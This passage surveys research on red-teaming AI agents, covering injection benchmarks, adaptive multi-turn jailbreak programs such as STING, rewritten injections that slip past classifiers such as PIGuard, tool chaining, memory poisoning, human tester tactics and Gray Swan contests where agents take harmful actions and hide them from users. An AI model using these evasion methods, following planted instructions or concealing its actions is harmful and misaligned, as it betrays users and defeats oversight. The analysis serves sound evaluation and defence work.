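Chen and colleagues built working replicas of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, covering 14 areas of work. Each replica has its own database and runs in an isolated container, and testers can reset it to any saved state. The agent sees the same tool names, descriptions and result formats as in the real service. The test set contains 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,998 tests of indirect attacks and 1,878 tests of direct misuse, and each attack has its own program to check the outcome.

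Their environment lets an attacker write in more places than AgentDojo does. Besides emails and web pages, an attacker can alter the description of a tool or a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent framework (the software that runs the loop of calls) followed 26.7% of injections in ordinary data, 63.4% of those in tool descriptions and 83.3% of those in skills. These threats are not equally likely, because anyone can send an email but few people can edit a company's tools. Still, the figures suggest that a test limited to emails and web pages could miss an agent's weakest point.

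The table gives the overall results, with the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Framework and model | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, indirect attacks | ASR, direct misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
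| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.3% | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

Chen and colleagues say that Claude Code was the most robust agent against both kinds of attack, but in their results, indirect attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5.

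The gpt-oss-120b agent has the third-lowest attack success rate for indirect attacks, but it completed barely a third of the ordinary tasks. In customer-records work, it completed 4.2% of them and carried out 9.3% of the attackers' goals. Its low attack success rate was partly due to how little it completed at all. AgentDojo controls for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether it can do the task. Chen and colleagues also gave their agents the harmful goals directly, but to check that the goals were severe. Almost all the agents refused, which confirmed the severity but did not show whether they could have achieved the goals. The study did not measure utility under attack, so its results cannot show whether an agent stops work whenever it notices an injection.

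All the agents faced the same attacks, which an automated attacker had refined in up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework. Chen and colleagues kept only the attacks that had worked on the stand-in, then replayed them unchanged. This makes the results easy to compare, but it may put agents that resemble the stand-in at a disadvantage. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 35.6% of the time in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenClaw's safer design, but some of it could exist because the attacks were refined in OpenAI's framework. Attackers that adapt to each agent would give a fairer comparison of the two designs.

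### Testing one call instead of a whole run

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) question in *Breaking Agent Backbones* whether testers need a whole environment. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding software must send it everything relevant each time, including the user's request, the earlier tool calls and their results. The model's next tool call depends only on this history.

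To test how the model behaves at the moment of attack, a tester can therefore write out that history, insert the attack and call the model once. Bazinska and colleagues call this a threat snapshot. It consists of the agent's situation, the full text the model would receive, a rule for inserting the attack, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1. For the hotel agent, the text would end with the search results and the planted review, and the score would depend on whether the model's next tool call books the hotel in Paris.

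The b3 benchmark has ten snapshots of different applications, each at three levels of defence. Players of an online game wrote 194,331 different attacks on them, and its developers selected 210 of the strongest. Each application's 21 attacks run five times at each level, so a full test of a model takes 3,150 calls, and testers don't have to build mailboxes or booking systems. Across 31 models, letting a model reason before answering generally made it less vulnerable, while larger models without reasoning were no safer than smaller ones. The choice of attacks affected the ranking of models more than the choice of snapshots did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the attacks released publicly.

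The argument about memory is sound because if two runs have exactly the same history, the model has no other information that could make it behave differently. A snapshot also lets testers examine a dangerous situation that a full simulation might reach only once in a thousand runs. In the earlier holiday photo example, a snapshot taken just before the agent empties the bin would include both earlier deletions, so testers could check whether the model detects that it is about to delete the last copy.

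But someone has to think of that situation first, and a snapshot does not measure whether an attacker can bring it about. The chance of harm in a real run depends on more than the model's reaction:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{state}) \times P(\text{bad call} \mid \text{state}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{bad call}).$$

The snapshot estimates the middle term. Suppose that the agent opens the planted review in 10% of runs, that the model then tries to make the attacker's booking in half of those runs, and that 80% of those attempts go through. The snapshot estimate is 50%, but harm occurs in 4% of runs. A snapshot can also underestimate harm, because it samples only one call, while the review stays in the history and can influence each later call.

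Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. AgentDojo doesn't fully measure this likelihood either, because its designers put injections where they expect the agent to look. It does test whether the agent reaches an injection through its own tool calls and then completes the attack.

Attacks with several steps are harder to represent. Bazinska and colleagues suggest dividing them into a series of snapshots, even for conversational attacks like Crescendo, but acknowledge that this may be difficult for long attacks. In AgentDojo's hardest travel goal, GPT-4o often either booked the expensive hotel or sent the user's details, but the complete attack never worked. Separate snapshots of the two steps could therefore each show a serious weakness even though the whole attack failed. To predict the result of the whole attack,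 a tester would need to include in the second snapshot the history that the model itself produced in the first step, which means running the agent again.

The same fixed history may also suit some models better than others, because it can contain tool calls that a particular model would never have made. b3 does not measure utility, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible score. Snapshots make it easier to choose between models and find weak reactions, but estimating how often an attack would succeed against a complete agent requires running that agent in an environment.

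## Experiments with adaptive attackers against tool-using agents

The attacks in b3 and the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform stay the same whatever the agent under test does. STING, the program that Talokar and colleagues built on AgentHarm's tools and rubrics, changes its approach after each reply. It tests direct misuse, and four language models share the work of simulating a malicious user:

- The strategist invents a harmless-looking persona for the user and splits the harmful goal into phases that suit it.
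- The attacker plays the persona and pursues one phase at a time.
- The refusal detector reports whether the agent refused, and why.
- If there was no refusal, the phase-completion checker decides whether the agent produced what the phase called for. An offer to help doesn't count, and neither does a link for the user to follow.

Suppose a spiteful housemate wants an agent to destroy every copy of the owner's holiday photos, and the agent refuses when asked outright. The strategist might invent a user who is clearing a laptop before selling it. In the first phase, the agent could be asked to find the largest folders. Later phases could have it delete the folder with the photos, delete old emails with attachments, and empty the recycle bin. If the agent objects to deleting the folder, the attacker reads the refusal detector's explanation and tries again with another reason, such as a full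 disk. Once the checker confirms that the folder is gone, the attacker moves on to the emails. The attack succeeds when the agent has completed every phase.

The program tries up to ten strategies per prompt, each for at most ten turns, and stops at the first success. Talokar and colleagues ran it on 176 prompts, four versions of each of 44 AgentHarm behaviours. The table gives AgentHarm's harm score, which allows partial credit. The last column shows results for X-Teaming, the chat attack described earlier, with access to the same tools.

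| Target | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies | X-Teaming, up to 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% | 2.2% |

The comparison favours STING, because its score for each prompt is the highest that any of its strategies achieved, while the plain request gets one try. An agent that completes the task in one of five conversations and does nothing in the other four has an average score of 20% but a best score of 100%. Extra attempts must therefore explain part of the rise. With five strategies, the gains are only 1.7 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 5.4 points on GPT-5.1, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap those for single prompts.

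Retrying explains the gains of 26 points on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 33 on Qwen3-Next less convincingly. Going from five strategies to ten added less than five points on any model, and X-Teaming scored lower than the plain requests even though it also had several tries. The score for STING's first strategy alone would show how much the phased conversation adds, but the published harm scores cover only budgets of five and ten. Talokar and colleagues separately track how many strategies the program needs for its first success.

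Completing every phase is also not quite the same as carrying out the task. When the prompts named the tools to use, GPT-5.1's harm score rose from 31.4% to 36.7%, but the share of prompts on which it completed every phase fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. Talokar and colleagues attribute such mismatches partly to some models completing a phase from their own knowledge, without calling a tool. Those cases are closer to chat failures than to agent failures.

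### Languages and defences

Earlier studies of chatbots found that models were easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data. Talokar and colleagues tested three of the models in their study in English and six other languages and found no consistent pattern. Gemini 3 Flash was jailbroken sooner in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. Qwen3-Next took longer to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu, apparently because it used the tools less well in those languages, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference. All three did about equally well on harmless tasks in every language, so being less capable in some languages does not seem to have hidden that they were less safe.

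An attacker can still benefit from switching languages. Against GPT-5.1, STING completed every phase on 44.3% of the prompts in English and on 77.3% in at least one of the seven languages. Trying all seven also gives the attacker seven times as many attempts, and the study doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of extra attempts.

Talokar and colleagues then tried several defences on Qwen3-Next. In English, Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that blocks suspicious user messages, lowered STING's harm score by 3.8%. A system prompt that told the agent to refuse if the conversation as a whole revealed a harmful plan lowered the score by 38.9%, but it also lowered performance on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The classifier looked for attacks in individual messages, which STING writes to look innocent.

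These reductions are relative, so a 38.9% reduction takes Qwen3-Next's score from about 68% to about 41%, which is still above the 35.1% it scored on single prompts with no defence. The system prompt reduced harmful completion in English by 41.1% on Gemini 3 Flash but by only 13.8% on GPT-5.1.

### Chat attacks moved into agents

X-Teaming's poor results are surprising, since it succeeded on more than 90% of objectives against several chat models. Talokar and colleagues attribute them to the fact that it was designed for chat. A persuasive conversation can get a model to describe a harmful action in full without getting it to call the tools in the right order, and the harm score depends mostly on those calls.

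The two programs also had different planners. X-Teaming used Qwen3-Next for every role, while STING's strategist was Gemini 3 Pro. When Talokar and colleagues replaced all four of STING's models with weaker ones, its English score on Qwen3-Next fell from 67.9% to 55.7%, and nearly all of the loss came from the weaker strategist. But 55.7% is about twice X-Teaming's score on that target, so a better planner can't fully explain STING's higher score.

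In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran chat attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with and without tools, using 200 behaviours from HarmBench as the objectives. In their program, a language model acts as an auditor. It gets the attack's next message from a separate service, sends it to the target, and can delete a failed exchange from the target's history. In the version with tools, the auditor can also simulate the results of the target's tool calls. Each attack kept its own scoring instructions, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

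| Attack | ASR without tools | ASR with tools | Objectives gained | Objectives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |
| ActorBreaker | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |

Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on, while ActorBreaker's early role planning may benefit from a more concrete setting. They did not test this explanation, and a model this small might simply write worse answers when it also has to manage tools. ActorBreaker's gain is weak evidence because only 42 of the 74 objectives whose result changed went in the attacker's favour, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

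The number of objectives whose results changed matters more than the averages. When the target gained tools, between 48 and 87 of the 200 objectives switched from failure to success or the reverse, so a developer who had tested only the chat version would have a poor idea of which requests the agent would fulfil.

Even if an attacker can delete a failed exchange from the conversation, that doesn't unsend an email the agent has already sent. Dou and Yang's simulated tools don't impose this limit.

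### How far a better single injection goes

An attacker who plants text in an email or a web page usually can't hold a conversation with the agent, but can still change the text after seeing what works. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much this helps. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then ranked among the most resistant models.

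The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers develop new injections for this model, using some of the tasks in the simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so the attackers had not needed to know those environments in detail.

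CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times on five harmful goals, including sending a login code to a stranger and running a malicious program. The average attack success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached nearly 100%, so attacks on some combinations of task and goal must have failed almost every time.

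The goals also differed in severity. One was to make the agent email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then write a ransom demand. Attacks with this goal succeeded less often than those with most of the others, but a single success would do far more damage than an unwanted but harmless email. An average success rate over the five goals doesn't account for this difference.

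Skilled people wrote those injections by hand, which makes the test hard to repeat on each new agent. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the rewriting:

1. The program tries some existing injections on the agent and ranks them by how often they work.
2. A language model reads the ranking and guesses why some did better, including what kind of defence might be active.
3. It writes one new injection, usually by revising or combining the best ones so far.
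4. The program plants the new injection, counts its successes and adds it to the ranking.

Steps 2 to 4 run six times for each of the attacker's goals. If $C$ is the set of user tasks in which the agent reads the planted text, the score of an injection $x$ is

$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's goal in task } c].$$

A planted hotel review that works in 3 of 20 booking tasks scores 3. The attacker sees only this score, not the agent's reasoning or the defence. Like PAIR, the attack is adaptive but involves no conversation.

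Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on 389 cases from AgentDojo, comparing the rewritten injections with the benchmark's standard fixed injection. The table shows results for four of the defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed injection | ASR, rewritten injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier deletes sentences that look like injected instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% |
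| ProtectAI | Another classifier of the same kind | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes injected instructions from tool results | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | A language model plans the tool calls from the user's request and checks departures from the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Ma and colleagues trace an example in which the PIGuard filter lets a rewritten injection through because nothing in it reads as an instruction. The injection is written as ordinary entries in the document the user asked the agent to act on, and the agent acts on it as part of the user's task.

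The size of the effect depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the ASR against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it rose to 8.2%, and even without an attack, the filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Developers who relied on the fixed injection would have seen a perfect security score and might have accepted that loss of usefulness in exchange for it.

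Most of the increase came early. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting and 30.8% after twelve. Some of the starting injections also came from other published attack methods. The gain may therefore come largely from abandoning AgentDojo's well-known wording and less from learning about the defence. Telling the attacker which attempts the filter had caught lowered the ASR to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow.

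Defences that limit what the agent can do resisted attacks better. CaMeL has one language model write a program from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. ROPE, which several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed, blocks a sensitive tool call if one of its values came from untrusted text instead of the user. Neither has to recognise an injection, so rewording one does little to help the attacker. However, CaMeL reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. These defences were also tested only against a limited attacker in these experiments. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2026), in which attackers with full knowledge of a defence and far more computing power achieved an ASR above 90% against many published defences.

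Rewritten injections against PIGuard also succeeded more often when the user left the choice of action to the document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. They succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and its details. The higher figure comes from 24 cases built on only four user tasks, but the difference is consistent with AgentRedBench, in which attacks rarely worked when the user had set an explicit limit.

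### Fresh and replayed attacks in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a team of agents instead of a single one. Five agents, all running the same model, operate a text-based simulation of a nuclear power plant. One commands, three handle different parts of the plant, and one reviews decisions as a safety adviser. An attacker can write to them as an outsider, a false insider, a supplier or a compromised assistant program.

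The attacker can send up to ten messages per session and gets a short summary of the effects after each one. A check of the plant's state determines whether the attack succeeded, and the run ends as soon as the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. The simulator is too simple to support conclusions about real reactors, so the results concern how the agents handle pressure from an attacker.

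Lee and colleagues attacked two of the models with an attacker model that wrote new messages during each session. They also replayed the attacker's messages from 149 recorded sessions, unchanged, against four models.

| Model running the team | ASR, fresh attacks | ASR, replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | not tested | 12.1% |
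| Qwen3.5-35B | not tested | 11.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like the safest model on the replayed attacks but much weaker than GPT-5.4-mini on fresh ones. The two models differ by only four sessions on the replayed attacks, which could easily be chance, while the difference on fresh attacks is well beyond the margin of error. A tester who had only the recordings would have missed it. But the drop between the columns doesn't measure adaptation alone, because the recordings are a selected set with a different mix of plant conditions and defences.

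No replayed session defeated all four models, although 50 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, and suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could stop far more attacks than any one of them. But chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If each model failed independently at its own rate, the expected number of sessions that defeat at least one would be

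$$149 \times (1 - 0.886 \times 0.913 \times 0.879 \times 0.886) \approx 55,$$

and the expected number that defeat all four would be about 0.02. The actual failures overlap slightly more than that. Each model faced each recording only once, so it is unclear whether a session that defeated a model would do so again. Replaying the sessions several times would show whether the models really have different weaknesses or just fail unpredictably.

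The defences had different effects on the two models that faced fresh attacks. Switching on ten layers of guardrails lowered the ASR for GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1% to 20.2%, but the ASR for Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 36.4% to 38.5%. In one setting with both the guardrails and the safety adviser, attackers succeeded in 1 of 72 sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 31 of 72 against Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues warn that this extreme contrast comes from a single setting and needs repeating. The adviser runs on the same model as the rest of the team, and in the logs the Claude adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser vetoed.

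### Which failures need several steps

An attacker and an agent can take different numbers of steps. CAISI's ransom goal requires a long series of actions from the agent, but the attacker plants only one piece of text. A multi-step attack is necessary for a failure only if no single message or injection, however well written, would have produced it.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for attacks that unfold over many steps. It has 644 harmful tasks in 28 environments and covers five types of attack. Language models acting as planner, attacker and judge adjust the attack as it proceeds. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the six agents tested.

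| Attack type | How it works | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | The user persuades the agent over several messages to do the whole harmful task | 59.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | The user requests tool calls that look harmless one by one but together complete the task | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Text on successive pages shifts the agent's aim, for example from a low price to a certain brand | 73.7% | 5.3% |
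| Task injection | Linked injections lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through plausible steps | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Memory poisoning | Planted text enters the agent's long-term memory and influences a later task | 51.3% | 38.8% |

Jiang and colleagues report an overall ASR of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the average of its five results is 60.2%. For the other five agents, the overall figure matches the average.

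One experiment compared linked task injections with a one-shot attack, AgentDojo's standard message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The linked injections raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o. The gain on Gemini 3 Flash was two percentage points, and neither attack ever worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The extra steps may not have caused the gain, because the linked injections also had a planner and feedback from the agent, while the one-shot message was fixed. CAISI's red-teamers raised the attack success rate by 70 points without adding any steps, so better wording might have produced the 19-point gain on GPT-5.1. Jiang and colleagues found that extra turns helped the attacker more than extra rewrites. But a chain of linked injections can't succeed until it has enough turns to finish, so some of that effect follows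 from the design.

Memory poisoning does need more than one step, since the attacker plants something in the agent's memory during one task and the harm occurs in a later one. A test that clears the memory between tasks can't detect this. The attacker may need only one well-written email, though, so the attack may be multi-step more because of the agent's memory than because of anything the attacker does.

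Tool chaining is the best evidence that splitting a task matters. Jiang and colleagues checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused their harmful tasks when it received them openly, yet the chained version succeeded 94.6% of the time. This comparison does not show whether the requests had to arrive in separate messages. Ha and colleagues folded whole chat attacks into single prompts and many worked, so a single message listing all the tool calls might work on an agent too. STING does not answer the question either, because its single prompts state the harmful goal openly and do not list the phases. NRT-Bench can also run one-message attacks, but its main results include none, so they cannot show whether its attackers needed several turns.

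Splitting a task leaves filters with less to detect, so it can help an attacker even if one long message would also work. A classifier that scans tool results for malicious instructions reduced the success rate of task injection against AgentLAB's Qwen-3 agent from 93.1% to 6.9%. The classifier probably worked because the linked injections still contain instructions, though PIGuard's results suggest that an attacker could rewrite many of them to get through. Tool chaining presents a filter with only a series of ordinary requests. It still succeeded between 46.7% and 66.5% of the time across the six agents when Llama Guard, a safety classifier, checked for harmful messages.

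## Human testers and public competitions

People also attack models directly, either as paid professionals or as entrants in public contests. Scale AI, which does commercial red-teaming, compared paid testers with automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for four defences built on Llama-3-8B, with 240 HarmBench behaviours as the objectives.

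Most of the testers had already red-teamed at least three leading models before release. They worked through a chat window, without access to the model's internals. For each behaviour, the procedure was:

1. One tester has up to 30 minutes and rates the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success.
2. After a partial success, a second tester starts from scratch, without seeing the first tester's work.
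3. A reviewer checks each full success. If the reviewer rejects it, a third tester starts again and a second reviewer checks the outcome.
4. GPT-4o reads the approved conversations and discards any that it does not consider harmful.

The human testers therefore had at most three attempts and 90 minutes per behaviour. The table compares their attack success rate (ASR) with that of six automated single-prompt attacks. The last column gives the share of behaviours for which at least one of the six worked.

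| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All six combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT (training against disturbed activations) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA (training to refuse partway through a reply) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET (a closed model with circuit breakers) | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues say that people achieved success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. Their results support both parts of that claim only for LAT and CYGNET. People stayed well below 70% against RR, and automated attacks already did well against DERTA. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used different settings.

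The human testers could hold a conversation and the automated attacks could not, so the comparison changes two things at once. The testers used more than one turn in 91.6% of their successes. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its code was not yet available. When Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran automated Crescendo attacks against circuit breakers on the same base model, 54.2% succeeded, close to the human testers' 51.7% against RR. The two studies used different objectives and counted successes differently, but much of the gap between people and programs may come from multi-turn conversation rather than human ingenuity.

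### What the testers noticed

Scale AI sorts such attacks into seven tactics, which it identified over dozens of commercial projects. One, much like Crescendo, spreads a harmful request across a series of messages that each look harmless. Others hide the request among harmless symbols or synonyms, put it in a fictional or urgent setting, or ask for a particular output format. Testers may also get the model to expand on a harmful statement, or supply an input designed to produce a certain reply. The seventh tactic is to ask directly, which was among the tactics that worked on all four defences.

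Afterwards, the testers described adjusting to each defence. RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, so some testers identified the words and set up substitutes for them with the model. Reversing meanings worked well on CYGNET but hardly at all on LAT, where one tester found another approach that worked.

The testers also noticed a fault that ASR does not measure. One reported that RR could break down over a harmless question, such as what doctors do, because the answer would mention disease. Another wrote that all the models were too safe to be worth using.

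Li and colleagues also tested "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. They applied one such method, RMU, and asked 43 questions about biology with possible weapons uses. The human testers found 30 minutes too short, so they worked without a time limit and spent 240 hours, or about five and a half hours per question. They recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined.

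The testers had no technical training in biosecurity, so they are unlikely to have supplied the answers themselves. Their successes are good evidence that RMU left some of the knowledge in place. However, people did worse against RMU than against any of the four HarmBench defences, and experts might have recovered more.

Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, with 2,912 attacker messages, as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). The percentages in the table imply 685 successes on HarmBench alone. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material, including many behaviours about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so developers who test against MHJ will see few attacks involving the most dangerous subjects.

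### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a month-long public contest in March and April 2025, with \$171,800 in prizes and sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people attacked agents running 22 models about 1.8 million times. These attacks produced more than 62,000 policy violations.

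The contest had 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, an agent scores job applicants from 1 to 10 and must give no more than 5 to anyone with too little experience. The entrant writes the summary on an underqualified applicant's CV and wins if the agent gives a score of 8 or more. This is an indirect prompt injection because the attack comes through the CV, not from the agent's user, who is the employer. In other scenarios, the entrant talks to the agent directly.

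Entrants got every model to commit every type of violation they were set, though the Claude models were the most resistant. Indirect attacks, which hide the instruction in a document, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and direct attacks in 5.7%. The two kinds mostly came with different scenarios, so hiding the instruction may not explain the whole gap. The combined success rate was 12.7% of sessions, or 3.4% of attempts (62,000 violations in 1.8 million attempts).

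Depending on the scenario, the judge was a program, a majority vote of three language models, or both. If the judge rejected an attack, the entrant could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals can correct the wrongful rejection of a successful attack, but nobody has a reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepts a failed one.

Zou and colleagues found several attacks that had been wrongly accepted. In one scenario, the agent was forbidden to write in French, and entrants won by getting it to write a minimum amount of French. One entrant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another, entrants had to get the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. One entrant persuaded it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so a price ten times as high seemed fair. Prize money gives people a strong reason to look for such gaps in the rules,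 so an automated judge that works well on ordinary transcripts may do worse in a contest.

Zou and colleagues then applied a stricter judge and collected 4,700 of the attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The maximum for 22 models and 44 scenarios is 4,840, so entrants must have succeeded several times in nearly every combination.

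The researchers replayed the attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario brought most models close to 100%. All these attacks had worked on some model before, so the figures measure how quickly an attacker with a good collection can succeed, and a beginner would take longer.

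### Attacks that stay hidden from the user

In Gray Swan's next large contest, reported in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the agent generally had to both carry out the attack and give a final reply that did not reveal it. Suppose the hotel agent from the earlier example reads a planted review and books the expensive room in Paris. If it tells the user, the user can cancel the booking. A reply that met the contest's condition might mention only the London booking.

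Two judges therefore assessed most attacks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that included concealment. The reply needed a score above 7 to pass. In 7 of the 41 scenarios, only the program's check counted.

The contest drew 464 participants, who competed for \$40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) counted as successes. Participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. The unsubmitted attempts count as failures, even if some would have passed judging.

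| Model | ASR with the concealment rule | Harmful action taken (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 16% |

The last column shows how much the condition matters. (The Claude figures are calculated from the published share of harmful actions that also passed the second judge.) When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply met the other criteria about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Opus 4.5. So a user of Opus 4.5 would have been more likely to see some sign of trouble, although nobody tested whether real users would notice it.

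Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37. Agents that used ordinary tools failed in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest the difference may be because they built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which could resemble the models' safety training more closely. If so, an artificial test environment might make some agents look less safe than they are.

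### How far the attacks transfer

An attack that works on several models is more dangerous than one that exploits a quirk of a single model. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. On Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, 16% worked, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

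Attacks that beat the more resistant models transferred best to other models. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that beat Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025, along with strong transfer between models from the same developer.

Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack strong enough to beat a well-trained model exploits a more basic weakness. But entrants beat Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, probably the easier ones to attack, so the 44 attacks that beat it may transfer well partly because every model does badly in those scenarios. Replaying the attacks that beat each model, using only those scenarios, would distinguish between the two explanations.

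Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they had originally worked against. For the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% worked again, but chance could still have played a large part in the original successes. Each replay was a single attempt, so a low transfer rate can reflect unreliable attacks as well as differences between models.

Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with little change. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with its own controls, and these succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. In the spring 2025 contest, a single-message template caused violations in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A defence that recognises one such template could block many recorded attacks but do little against a new one.

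### How prizes shape the data

The spring 2025 contest awarded prizes for total successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. These rules reward finding a working attack and reusing it everywhere, but they give entrants no reason to measure how reliably it works. Zou and colleagues warn that the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added late, after entrants had had weeks to practise.

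Entrants also choose where to spend their effort. In the contest with the concealment rule, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues reduced one bias by giving each participant a different set of random names for the models, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. They found no clear link between the number of attackers and a model's ASR, so the large difference between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably real, but small differences between models are less certain.

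Another contest shows how misleading the share of successful attempts can be. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) asked more than 500 people to write injections for AgentDojo, with and without various defences. The rules favoured short attacks, and anyone could take over a \$200 prize by finding a shorter one. In 17 of 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, adding the PromptGuard classifier seemed to raise the ASR from 9.3% to 23.8%.

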